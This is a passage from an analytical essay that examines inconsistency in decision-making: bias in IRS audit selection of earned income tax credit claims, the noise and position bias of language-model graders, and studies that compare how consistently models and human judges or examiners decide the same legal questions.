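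These simulations are indirect evidence, because the IRS keeps its selection formulas secret. They are still persuasive, because official documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding ineligible credit claims, and simulating audit selection with that goal produced audit rates close to the actual ones.

### A rule can be repeatable and unequal

Suppose two claimants have each underpaid by $3,000. Ann wrongly claimed her nephew, and her whole underpayment is an excess credit. Bob left out business income, so $2,500 of his underpayment is ordinary income tax and only $500 is excess credit. A program that audits every return with an excess credit above $1,000 will audit Ann but not Bob. It will make the same choice on a second run, and so will a copy in another office.

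Such a program has no noise of any kind, so a noise audit would find none. But if the law is meant to treat people who owe the same amount alike, the program is wrong about taxpayers like Ann and Bob every time. This is bias, though it may not show up in an overall average. With a fixed number of audits, choosing one group too often means choosing another too seldom, and the errors cancel. Averaging the errors separately for each group reveals the bias. Running the program more often would not remove it, just as repetition does not correct a model grader that is stable but biased.

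The IRS could reply that Ann and Bob are not alike, because it has good reasons to pursue credit claims. Estimates suggest that around 25% of EITC payments are improper. Auditing an EITC return also costs the IRS only about $23 on average, compared with about $370 if the return reports substantial business income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) adds that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who work by mail but 25–40% of those who conduct audits in person.

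Cost is a weaker defence than it appears. In the simulations, returns chosen for their predicted unpaid tax had underpaid by $10,164 on average, and returns chosen for their predicted credit overclaims had underpaid by $5,952. The difference is far larger than the extra cost of the audits. It may overstate the gain, since the IRS doesn't collect everything it detects, and with a fixed staff the agency would have to audit fewer EITC returns.

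Switching to total unpaid tax would not equalize audit rates either. The IRS would then audit non-Black claimants more often than Black claimants, because more of them have very large underpayments. Whether that is unfair depends on which differences between taxpayers should matter. The IRS's actual selection is harder to defend, because Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were audited more often than non-Black claimants who owed similar amounts or had overclaimed similar amounts of credit.

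### The response of the IRS

In May 2023, IRS head Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency did not consider race when choosing returns to audit, but that its initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. In September, Werfel (2023) reported that internal work had validated the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits and said the IRS had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

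The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found other problems. According to its *Tax Enforcement* (2024), some risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations but had completed none by January 2025. A panel of outside advisers could not judge whether the new scoring would reduce the gap, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

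A year later, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, reached a similar conclusion in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It confirmed that the IRS had cut these audits significantly, introduced a new scoring model and developed two machine-learning models to test as alternatives. One of the two selects returns for their business expenses, which follows a suggestion by Elzayn and colleagues. But the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap.

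Large staff cuts then changed the agency's plans. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and began about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new examinations from March to September 2025. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 26%, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The staff losses make it harder to shift effort from inexpensive audits of tax credits to audits of complicated business returns.

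Pressure to audit the credits has grown. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. The Treasury's advisers had blamed similar earlier figures for pushing the IRS towards more EITC audits. The agency is also using AI more to select returns, and Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited*, says this could lead to more audits by mail. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still fell mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers in September 2026.

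Fewer audits do not necessarily mean a smaller racial gap, because the ratio between the two groups' audit rates stays the same if both rates fall by half. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 applies to returns for 2014 and is not an estimate for 2026.

### Findings and rulings

If a taxpayer doesn't reply to a mail audit, the IRS generally disallows the claim without anyone judging the facts. Two parents equally entitled to a credit can therefore get different results because one moved and never saw the letter. GAO found that the IRS counts these cases as audits that led to a change, along with cases in which an examiner confirmed an error. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer letters, whether or not those filers broke the rules.

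When people do judge the facts, their answers can differ. The nearest thing to a noise audit in tax is to give the same invented household to many paid preparers. Money magazine did this in 1998 with 46 professionals, who returned 46 different answers, from about $34,000 to about $69,000 in tax. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (GAO, 2014) describes a small undercover test in which investigators took invented cases to 19 preparers. Only two calculated the right refund, and the errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. That lopsided range suggests some bias in the client's favour as well as noise.

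Both tests are old, and GAO's was very small. The magazine deliberately chose a complicated household, so the spread in its results is weak evidence about simple returns. The preparers' disagreements show that trained people can apply the same tax rules to the same facts and get different answers. But preparers work for the taxpayer, so their disagreements do not show how much government examiners differ.

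The selection studies do not measure that either. Elzayn and colleagues leave the conduct of audits, appeals and settlements to later research. The random audits might help researchers study examiners, because the IRS does not choose those returns for suspected errors. If an office also assigned them to its examiners at random, researchers could compare the examiners' average adjustments, as they compare judges' average sentences.

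Judges of the US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, are also hard to compare because many disputes settle before a ruling. A judge who encourages settlement may rule on a different mix of cases from a colleague who does not. A fair comparison would have to start from all the cases each judge received, including those that settled.

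## How often do model graders contradict themselves or each other?

Researchers can test a model grader by running it again on the same case or by changing one thing at a time, such as the order of the answers, the wording of the instructions or the grader itself. A grader that passes one of these tests can fail another badly.

Norman and colleagues collected the largest set of measurements, about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders, in March and April 2026. They used three sets of test cases. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, along with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers with the objectively correct one labelled, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. To keep the graders comparable, they turned off or limited the reasoning that many newer models write before answering. The same models might do better with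 full reasoning.

### A second run

A setting called temperature controls the randomness in a model's replies. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so a second run should in theory give the same verdict.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model made every comparison 50 times at temperature 1, the default. The flip rate, the share of runs that went against the most common verdict for that question, averaged 13.6%. The flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had rates above 20%. One question's rate reached 56%, which was possible because the graders could also call a tie, so the most common verdict could have less than half of the runs.

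Two single runs would disagree more often than the average suggests. If 14 runs in 100 go against the majority, two runs picked at random will differ about 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. However, Yagubyan shuffled the answers between runs, so the change in order may have caused some of the flips. The answers were also close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes this a harder test than most.

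Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining flips come from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Norman and colleagues also used temperature 0. Across the 17 graders they tested for repeatability, an average of 3.1% of single runs went against the majority on MT-Bench and 5.0% on JudgeBench.

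Except for any caused by the shuffled order in Yagubyan's test, these flips are occasion noise. Combining more runs makes the verdict more stable, but with diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching even 90% took 15 runs.

When the two models scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10, their scores for the same answer also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If one answer gets an 8 and another a 9, each from a single run, the difference could easily be chance.

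Repeatability also depends on the software around the model. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When they called the model directly, it gave the same rating on 99.8% of repeats. That figure fell to 68.4% when they ran it inside an agent harness, which is software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. On yes-or-no questions about facts, the figure fell less, from 100% to 91%. These results come from one model in one harness, but they suggest that developers should test a grader in the system where they will use it.

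### The same answers in the other order

Three hypothetical graders judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and the first answer is better in 50 of them. One grader always picks the first answer it reads, one tosses a coin, and one is always right.

| Test | Always picks the first | Tosses a coin | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a second run | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Verdict changes when the answers swap places | 100% | 50% | 0% |
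| Correct verdicts | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Kappa with the correct verdicts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A repeat test can't tell the first grader from the perfect one, but swapping the answers exposes it at once.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often one position won. Each answer appears once in each position, so a grader that ignores position should give each position half of the wins. They define position bias as the distance between one position's share of wins and one half. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means that the same position always wins, but it doesn't show which position the grader prefers.

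The 21 graders' scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. On the stated scale, 0.192 means that one position wins about 69% of the time. The table shows six of them. Repeat reliability measures agreement between runs, corrected for chance, and can be interpreted like kappa.

| Grader | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flips after a swap, MT-Bench | Flips after a swap, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
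|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.083 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable graders in the study, and they also had the two largest position biases. A strong preference for one position may make a grader more repeatable, because the grader then decides close cases the same way every time. A developer who chose a grader on repeatability alone would have picked Qwen, whose agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was among the lowest (kappa 0.289).

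However, Qwen's published position bias seems too high for its flip rate. If a grader must always name a winner, a position gains an advantage only when it wins a pair in both orders, which counts as a flip. Position bias can then be at most half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen. Ties might explain the mismatch, or the published position biases might be twice what the definition implies. Doubling fits the data well, since position bias exceeds the flip rate by no more than 0.006 for any of the 17 graders with both measurements. If the published figures are doubled, one position won about 60% of Qwen's comparisons, not 69%, and nearly all of Qwen's flips favoured that position.

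Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias was only 0.020 because its flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Many of them probably had little to do with order, since it also had the lowest repeat reliability of the 17 graders. A flip rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a grader favours one position or is erratic.

The damage from a grader's steady preference for one position depends on how the developer orders the answers. Suppose that a grader picks the first answer in 20% of pairs regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly, and that a new model gives better answers than the old one in 60% of pairs. If the new model's answers always come first, it wins 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% of the comparisons. If they always come second, it wins 48% and looks worse than the old model. With a random order it wins 58%, which is close to the true 60%,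 but a tenth of the individual verdicts are still wrong.

### Close answers

The order in which a grader sees two answers matters more when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 graders on 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the graders compared every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different strength, while in the hard set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

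| Grader | Inconsistent after a swap, easy pairs | Inconsistent after a swap, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

A grader that chose at random and never called a tie would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, so some of these graders did no better than chance on the hard set. Feng and colleagues say in their summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their results support that only for Gemini. They ran the graders at default temperatures, so these figures also include some occasion noise.

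The hard set is closer to training conditions, where a grader compares several answers from the same model. A developer who tests a grader on answers from strong and weak models may therefore overestimate how consistently it will assign rewards.

Feng and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, in which a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They counted how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, an average of 4.1 would have to change. Its verdict depended on the order of the answers in a quarter of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Most of the contradictions therefore came from comparing the same two answers in a different order, and very few from circular preferences.

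As a human baseline, 20 graduate students judged pairs from 50 of the questions. Their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These rates look similar to the models', but they include disagreement between people, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. Each model was compared only with itself.

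### Reworded instructions

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items using pairs of instructions with the same meaning but different wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the instructions unchanged so that they could subtract the grader's ordinary run-to-run variation. For example, if a grader gives the same verdict on 99% of unchanged repeats and 95% of rewordings, rewording has reduced its agreement by 4 percentage points.

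| Task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two chatbot answers | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to behave alike, so 25 graders provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as their threshold for practical importance. After allowing for the similarity between models, they could show a loss above that threshold only for coherence and factual correctness.

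The large loss on coherence comes partly from having five ratings to choose from. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the original scale were between neighbouring ratings, such as a 3 becoming a 4. These changes matter little if a developer averages many ratings, but more if a cut-off lies between 3 and 4.

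Subtracting run-to-run variation can make a less stable grader look less sensitive to wording. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating on every plain repeat and on 66.8% of rewordings, a drop of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash was less stable on both tests, at 67.0% and 61.6%, but its drop was only 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results with less than 90% agreement on repeats from the averages above.

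Recent, capable models still change some of their answers when a question is reworded. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer on 99.0% of factual questions when they were repeated exactly and 96.0% when they were reworded. For coherence ratings, its agreement fell from 91.6% on exact repeats to 73.6% on reworded versions.

The test depends on each pair of instructions meaning the same thing. The researchers checked the structure of the instructions, such as whether both allowed the same answers, but no independent person confirmed that the meanings matched. They tested no OpenAI models, but Yagubyan did, and the two wordings in that test led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so occasion noise alone is a less likely explanation, although verdicts on close questions could still flip by chance.

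A change of wording can make a grader harsher on every case, which resembles level noise, or only on certain cases, which resembles pattern noise. The agreement rates don't distinguish between the two. If a developer always uses the same wording, neither effect appears as scatter, and any error the wording causes is the same every time.

### Different scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects the scores graders give. They had six graders score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, converted the scores to a common range, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is 1 when the scores are identical and near 0 when differences between the items explain almost none of the variation.

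Agreement among each grader's three sets of scores averaged 0.949 when the task was to judge whether a text was toxic. On the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, it averaged 0.740, and for Mistral 7B, a small model, it was 0.479. The graders ran at temperature 1, so part of the disagreement is occasion noise. Still, scores on different scales are not interchangeable when the task is subjective.

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement with people, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. These gaps are small and come from 150 items, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, so the results don't justify a general rule that a 0–5 scale is better than a 0–10 scale.

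Switching from scores to direct comparisons has a larger effect. Feng and colleagues checked how often a grader's scores for two answers matched its choice between them. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched on 68.5% and 32.5%. Some mismatches may come from ties, since a grader that gives both answers an 8 may still pick one when asked to choose.

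### Typos in the answer

Small changes to an answer can also affect the verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied graders that look for social stereotypes. One of their questions describes two employees on a double shift and asks which one lacked stamina. The grader reads another model's answer and decides whether it picks one employee, the other or neither. The researchers added typos to about 30% of the longer words in 3,822 such answers and compared the verdicts before and after.

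The typos changed 1.2% of verdicts for Gemma 4 12B, 1.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Qwen 3 8B and 10.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and made the opposite change twice. Qwen made 112 changes towards naming a person and 20 away from it. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

Typos biased Llama's judgments, raising the share of responses it classified as pointing to a person from about 45% to about 51%. Averaging over more responses would not correct this bias. If some groups of writers make more typos than others, the bias would also affect their texts more.

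The 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions with different names filled in, but the pattern doesn't depend on a few unusual questions. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama leaned towards naming a person in 41 of the 42. However, the errors were computer-generated, and nobody checked whether each altered response kept its meaning. The typos may also have caused some of the changes by making names harder to match.

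### A different grader

Replacing one grader with another can add level and pattern noise, and also occasion noise if each model grades only once. Yagubyan's two graders agreed on the better answer for 22 of the 29 questions, a kappa of 0.51. These were majority verdicts from 50 runs, so most of the disagreement must come from stable differences between the two models.

Disagreement is greatest on open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues calculated how reliable the average score of a whole panel would be. On MT-Bench, their six models had a panel reliability of 0.632 and their twelve human raters had 0.899. The comparison favours the people, since averaging over more raters always increases reliability. A standard formula converts the reliability *R* of a panel of *k* raters into that of a single rater:

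R₁ = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For the people on MT-Bench, this gives 0.899 / (12 − 11 × 0.899) = 0.43. The table shows the same conversion for three of the tasks.

| Task | One person | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how similar two sentences are | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Score open-ended chatbot answers | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Score summaries | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The models agreed with each other slightly more than the people did when the task had a fairly clear answer, and much less when it didn't. The panel ranged from GPT-4o to the small Mistral 7B, so a panel of strong models might agree more.

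The best grader also depends on the cases. When Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 graders by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences could move a grader several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so the choice of grader matters a great deal there.

### When 85% agreement is a kappa of 0.48

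The strongest graders agreed with the human experts on about 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were only around 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). But that rate would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

Ties probably explain most of the rest. The 85% leaves out every comparison that the people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, people prefer the first answer in 40, the second in 40, and call 20 a tie. A grader picks each answer 50 times and never calls a tie. If it agrees with the people on 85% of the 80 comparisons with a winner, it matches them on 68 of those and on none of the ties, so overall agreement is 68%. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5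 = 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

A grader's low kappa on MT-Bench may come largely from picking a winner where people saw no difference, rather than from failing to tell good answers from poor ones. Human raters also disagree with each other. Yagubyan cites 81% agreement between them on MT-Bench, and Feng and colleagues cite 63%. Leaving ties out of only one figure would produce such a gap.

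### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench reported that model graders favoured certain positions and longer answers. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. The flip rates of 2% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much lower, but the earlier studies used different test cases, and Feng and colleagues' hard pairs show how much that can matter. Feng and colleagues did not test either model on those pairs. Both models flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, whereas the average over the 17 graders rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench.

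Newer models grade better in some respects and worse in others. Among OpenAI's main models, accuracy on JudgeBench, measured by kappa, rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. Their position bias on MT-Bench, a preference for answers in one position, also rose, from 0.045 to 0.053 and then 0.083. Qwen 3 8B, released in April 2025, repeated its own judgments more reliably than any of the 2026 models.

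Length bias seems to have almost disappeared. Earlier work attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to style and length. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They warn that this result comes from a single set of instructions.

The near-zero correlations between answer length and graders' choices may reflect how the researchers calculated them more than how the graders behave. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the human raters in MT-Bench chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A grader that agrees with those raters on 85% of these comparisons must choose the longer answer in at least 55% of them. That should produce a visible correlation with length, unless the few pairs with very large differences in length cancel it out. Even a clear correlation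 would not prove a bias, since longer answers are sometimes better. A more direct test would be to pad an answer without adding content and see whether the verdict changes.

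## Who is more consistent when people and models decide the same legal questions?

The figures for judges and model graders in the earlier sections come from different cases, so they can't show which group is more consistent. That comparison requires people and models to decide the same cases from the same material. In the few legal studies that have done this, the better models varied less than the people did and tended to settle on one reading of the law where people held several.

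### Fifteen bar-exam essays

In early 2026, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues held a mock Thai bar exam, which they describe in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). Forty-two law students and practitioners and eight language models wrote essays on three questions of partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each marked all 50 answers to one question, without knowing that some candidates were models. For five of the candidates, the other two examiners then marked the same answers without seeing the first mark.

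Fifteen answers each had three human marks, and Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked the same answers. The people and models were all given the question, the official marking regulation, the official solution and the candidate's answer, and they marked each answer out of 10.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It works like kappa, but handles more than two raters and counts a gap of five marks as worse than a gap of one.

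| Answers | Agreement among examiners | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 10 answers to questions 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The 5 answers to question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All except three disputed answers to question 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The models look far more consistent than the examiners overall, but the two groups were equally consistent on ten of the fifteen answers. On question 2, the examiners agreed less than they would have by chance. Three answers account for nearly all of the difference between the groups.

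### One missing provision

In the answer labelled C1, one of the three, the candidate correctly concluded that a seller could demand payment from a company. The official solution relies on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which makes an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The candidate made the good-faith argument but cited other provisions instead.

The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8. The models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

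Under the regulation, a correct conclusion scores 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. The regulation doesn't specify how to score an answer that omits the decisive provision. The strict examiner called the reasoning unusable because of the omission. The other two thought the answers still contained the substance and called the reasoning good, while the models rated it acceptable. Every model noticed the omission and named the missing provision in its written reasons for all three disputed answers.

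The strict examiner gave the three disputed answers 1, 1 and 2, about 5.6 marks below the average of the other two examiners. On the remaining twelve answers, the gap was about 0.7. This looks like pattern noise, since the examiner was severe about one kind of fault and otherwise close to the other two. Occasion noise is still possible because nobody marked an answer twice, but a passing mood is unlikely to lead an examiner to make the same judgment three times for the same reason.

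### Why the models' agreement doesn't make them right

If the strict examiner is right that C1 deserves a 1, the three models were too generous by 4.5 to 5 marks. If the other two examiners are right that it deserves about 7.5, the models were too severe by 1.5 to 2 marks. Either way, all three models erred in the same direction, so averaging their marks would not remove the error. The models are right only if the correct mark is a compromise that none of the examiners chose.

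The strict reading deserves to be taken seriously because the regulation allows it and, in a legal system built on a code, a lawyer who can't name the provision has arguably not shown why the client should win. A developer checking a model grader against people could easily miss this, because the examiners' average mark for C1 is 5.3 and the models would appear to have done very well.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 23 other models mark the 15 answers. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the disputed answers and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. The lowest, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3 but gave C1 a 5.5, so no model consistently applied the strict reading. The researchers point out that graders are usually chosen by how well they agree with a panel of people, which would rule out a strict model here because two of the three examiners were lenient.

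The claim that the models converged on the majority reading is a little too strong. The 22 models' average marks ranged from 5.2 to 8.5, and agreement among them was 0.56, well below the figure for the original three. Similar marks could also come from different reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because the conclusion was correct, even though its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two marks, 3.5 and 7.5, for all 15 answers.

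The sample is very small. The 95% confidence interval for agreement is −0.09 to 0.71 among the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 among the three models. Without the strict examiner, agreement between the other two is 0.76, about the same as among the models. Claude 4.6 Opus was both a marker and one of the five candidates, so it marked its own essays. The examiners also had no joint training session before marking, though one might have settled the point about the missing provision.

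Wide disagreement among people who mark law exams is not unusual. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts. The markers had the solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points.

### Asking the same legal question again

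In separate 2025 studies, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Purushothama and colleagues, and Choi reported that models' answers to legal questions could change when the question was repeated or reworded. Models from that time are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

The Thai study tested the consistency of newer models on a small scale. Each of the three main models marked the 15 answers three more times at temperature 0. Claude's runs agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.998. Gemini's alpha was 0.945, and GPT-5.4 Pro's was the lowest at 0.877. GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for the same answer typically varied by about 0.4 between runs, and for one answer by about 1.2. Differences of this size could matter near a pass mark, but they are small compared with the seven-mark gap between the examiners on C1. The examiners never marked an answer again, so the study can't show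 whether they were more or less stable than the models.

These repeats are an easy test because nothing changed between them. The models' agreement with each other fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the marking regulation, and to 0.47 when they withheld the official solution instead. Much of the agreement therefore came from comparing essays with a shared answer, which a court deciding a new case doesn't have.

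### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested a model on a task closer to judging than exam marking is. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was accused of war crimes before an international court, and the judge had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The case came in four versions, with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a lower-court decision that followed or departed from precedent.

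The federal judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions to make the model act more like the judges, with little success.

The experiment is relevant to whether similar cases are treated alike, though it doesn't measure noise directly. If the defendant's character is legally irrelevant, the judges could reach different results for two defendants in the same legal position, while GPT-4o could reach the same result for both.

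However, the failure to find an effect of precedent is weak evidence that judges ignore it. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each comparison has only about 15 judges on each side. Groups that small would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Which state's law applies?

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges. The case is a car accident involving more than one state, so the court must first decide which state's law to apply. A French report on the paper, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, says the experiment varied the court's own legal test, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

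A court in Wyoming follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. In this invented case, that was the state where both parties lived.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

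| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

If the judges' rate was the same in every version of the case, two judges given the same version would have disagreed about half the time. GPT-5's decisions did not vary in this way.

The 50% scores are harder to interpret because they don't show whether a model was erratic. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and could be wrong in every South Dakota case. It would then score 50% overall despite being perfectly consistent. The differences between models also show that not all language models follow rules strictly.

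Sympathy made no difference to the judges this time, which weakens any general conclusion from the war-crimes case that judges decide by sympathy. A wish to do justice does not easily explain why they departed from the law so often, either. If they had been using the freedom that a standard allows, they should have departed from the law mainly in the South Dakota cases. They followed the Wyoming rule somewhat more often than the South Dakota standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors.

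Federal judges normally have law clerks to research technical points like this one, so they probably do better than 52% in practice. With only 61 judges, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%.

### Law or justice

A much larger comparison covers cases where following the rule conflicts with reaching a just result. For *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments with short invented cases. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the same cases as laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

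The models were far more consistent than the people, but also far more rigid. People weighed the rule against the justice of the result, whereas the models largely followed whichever of the two they were instructed to follow and ignored the other. The models became only somewhat more flexible when asked to consider how sympathetic a party was.

The consistency therefore depends on both the model and its instructions. One sentence in the prompt can reverse a whole class of decisions, affecting every party whose case is decided with that prompt. With human judges, no single person has that much influence over so many results.

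### Is a uniform reading a gain?

Supporters of using models in court think the technology is already good enough to help judges interpret contracts and statutes, according to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which argues against them. The Wyoming cases are the best evidence for the supporters' view. The rule has one right answer, nobody benefits when judges get it wrong, and two people injured in the same crash should not have different states' laws applied to them because they had different judges. For questions like this, the uniformity of the best models is a clear advantage.

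Posner himself doubts that the same is true of judging in general. In his lecture, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

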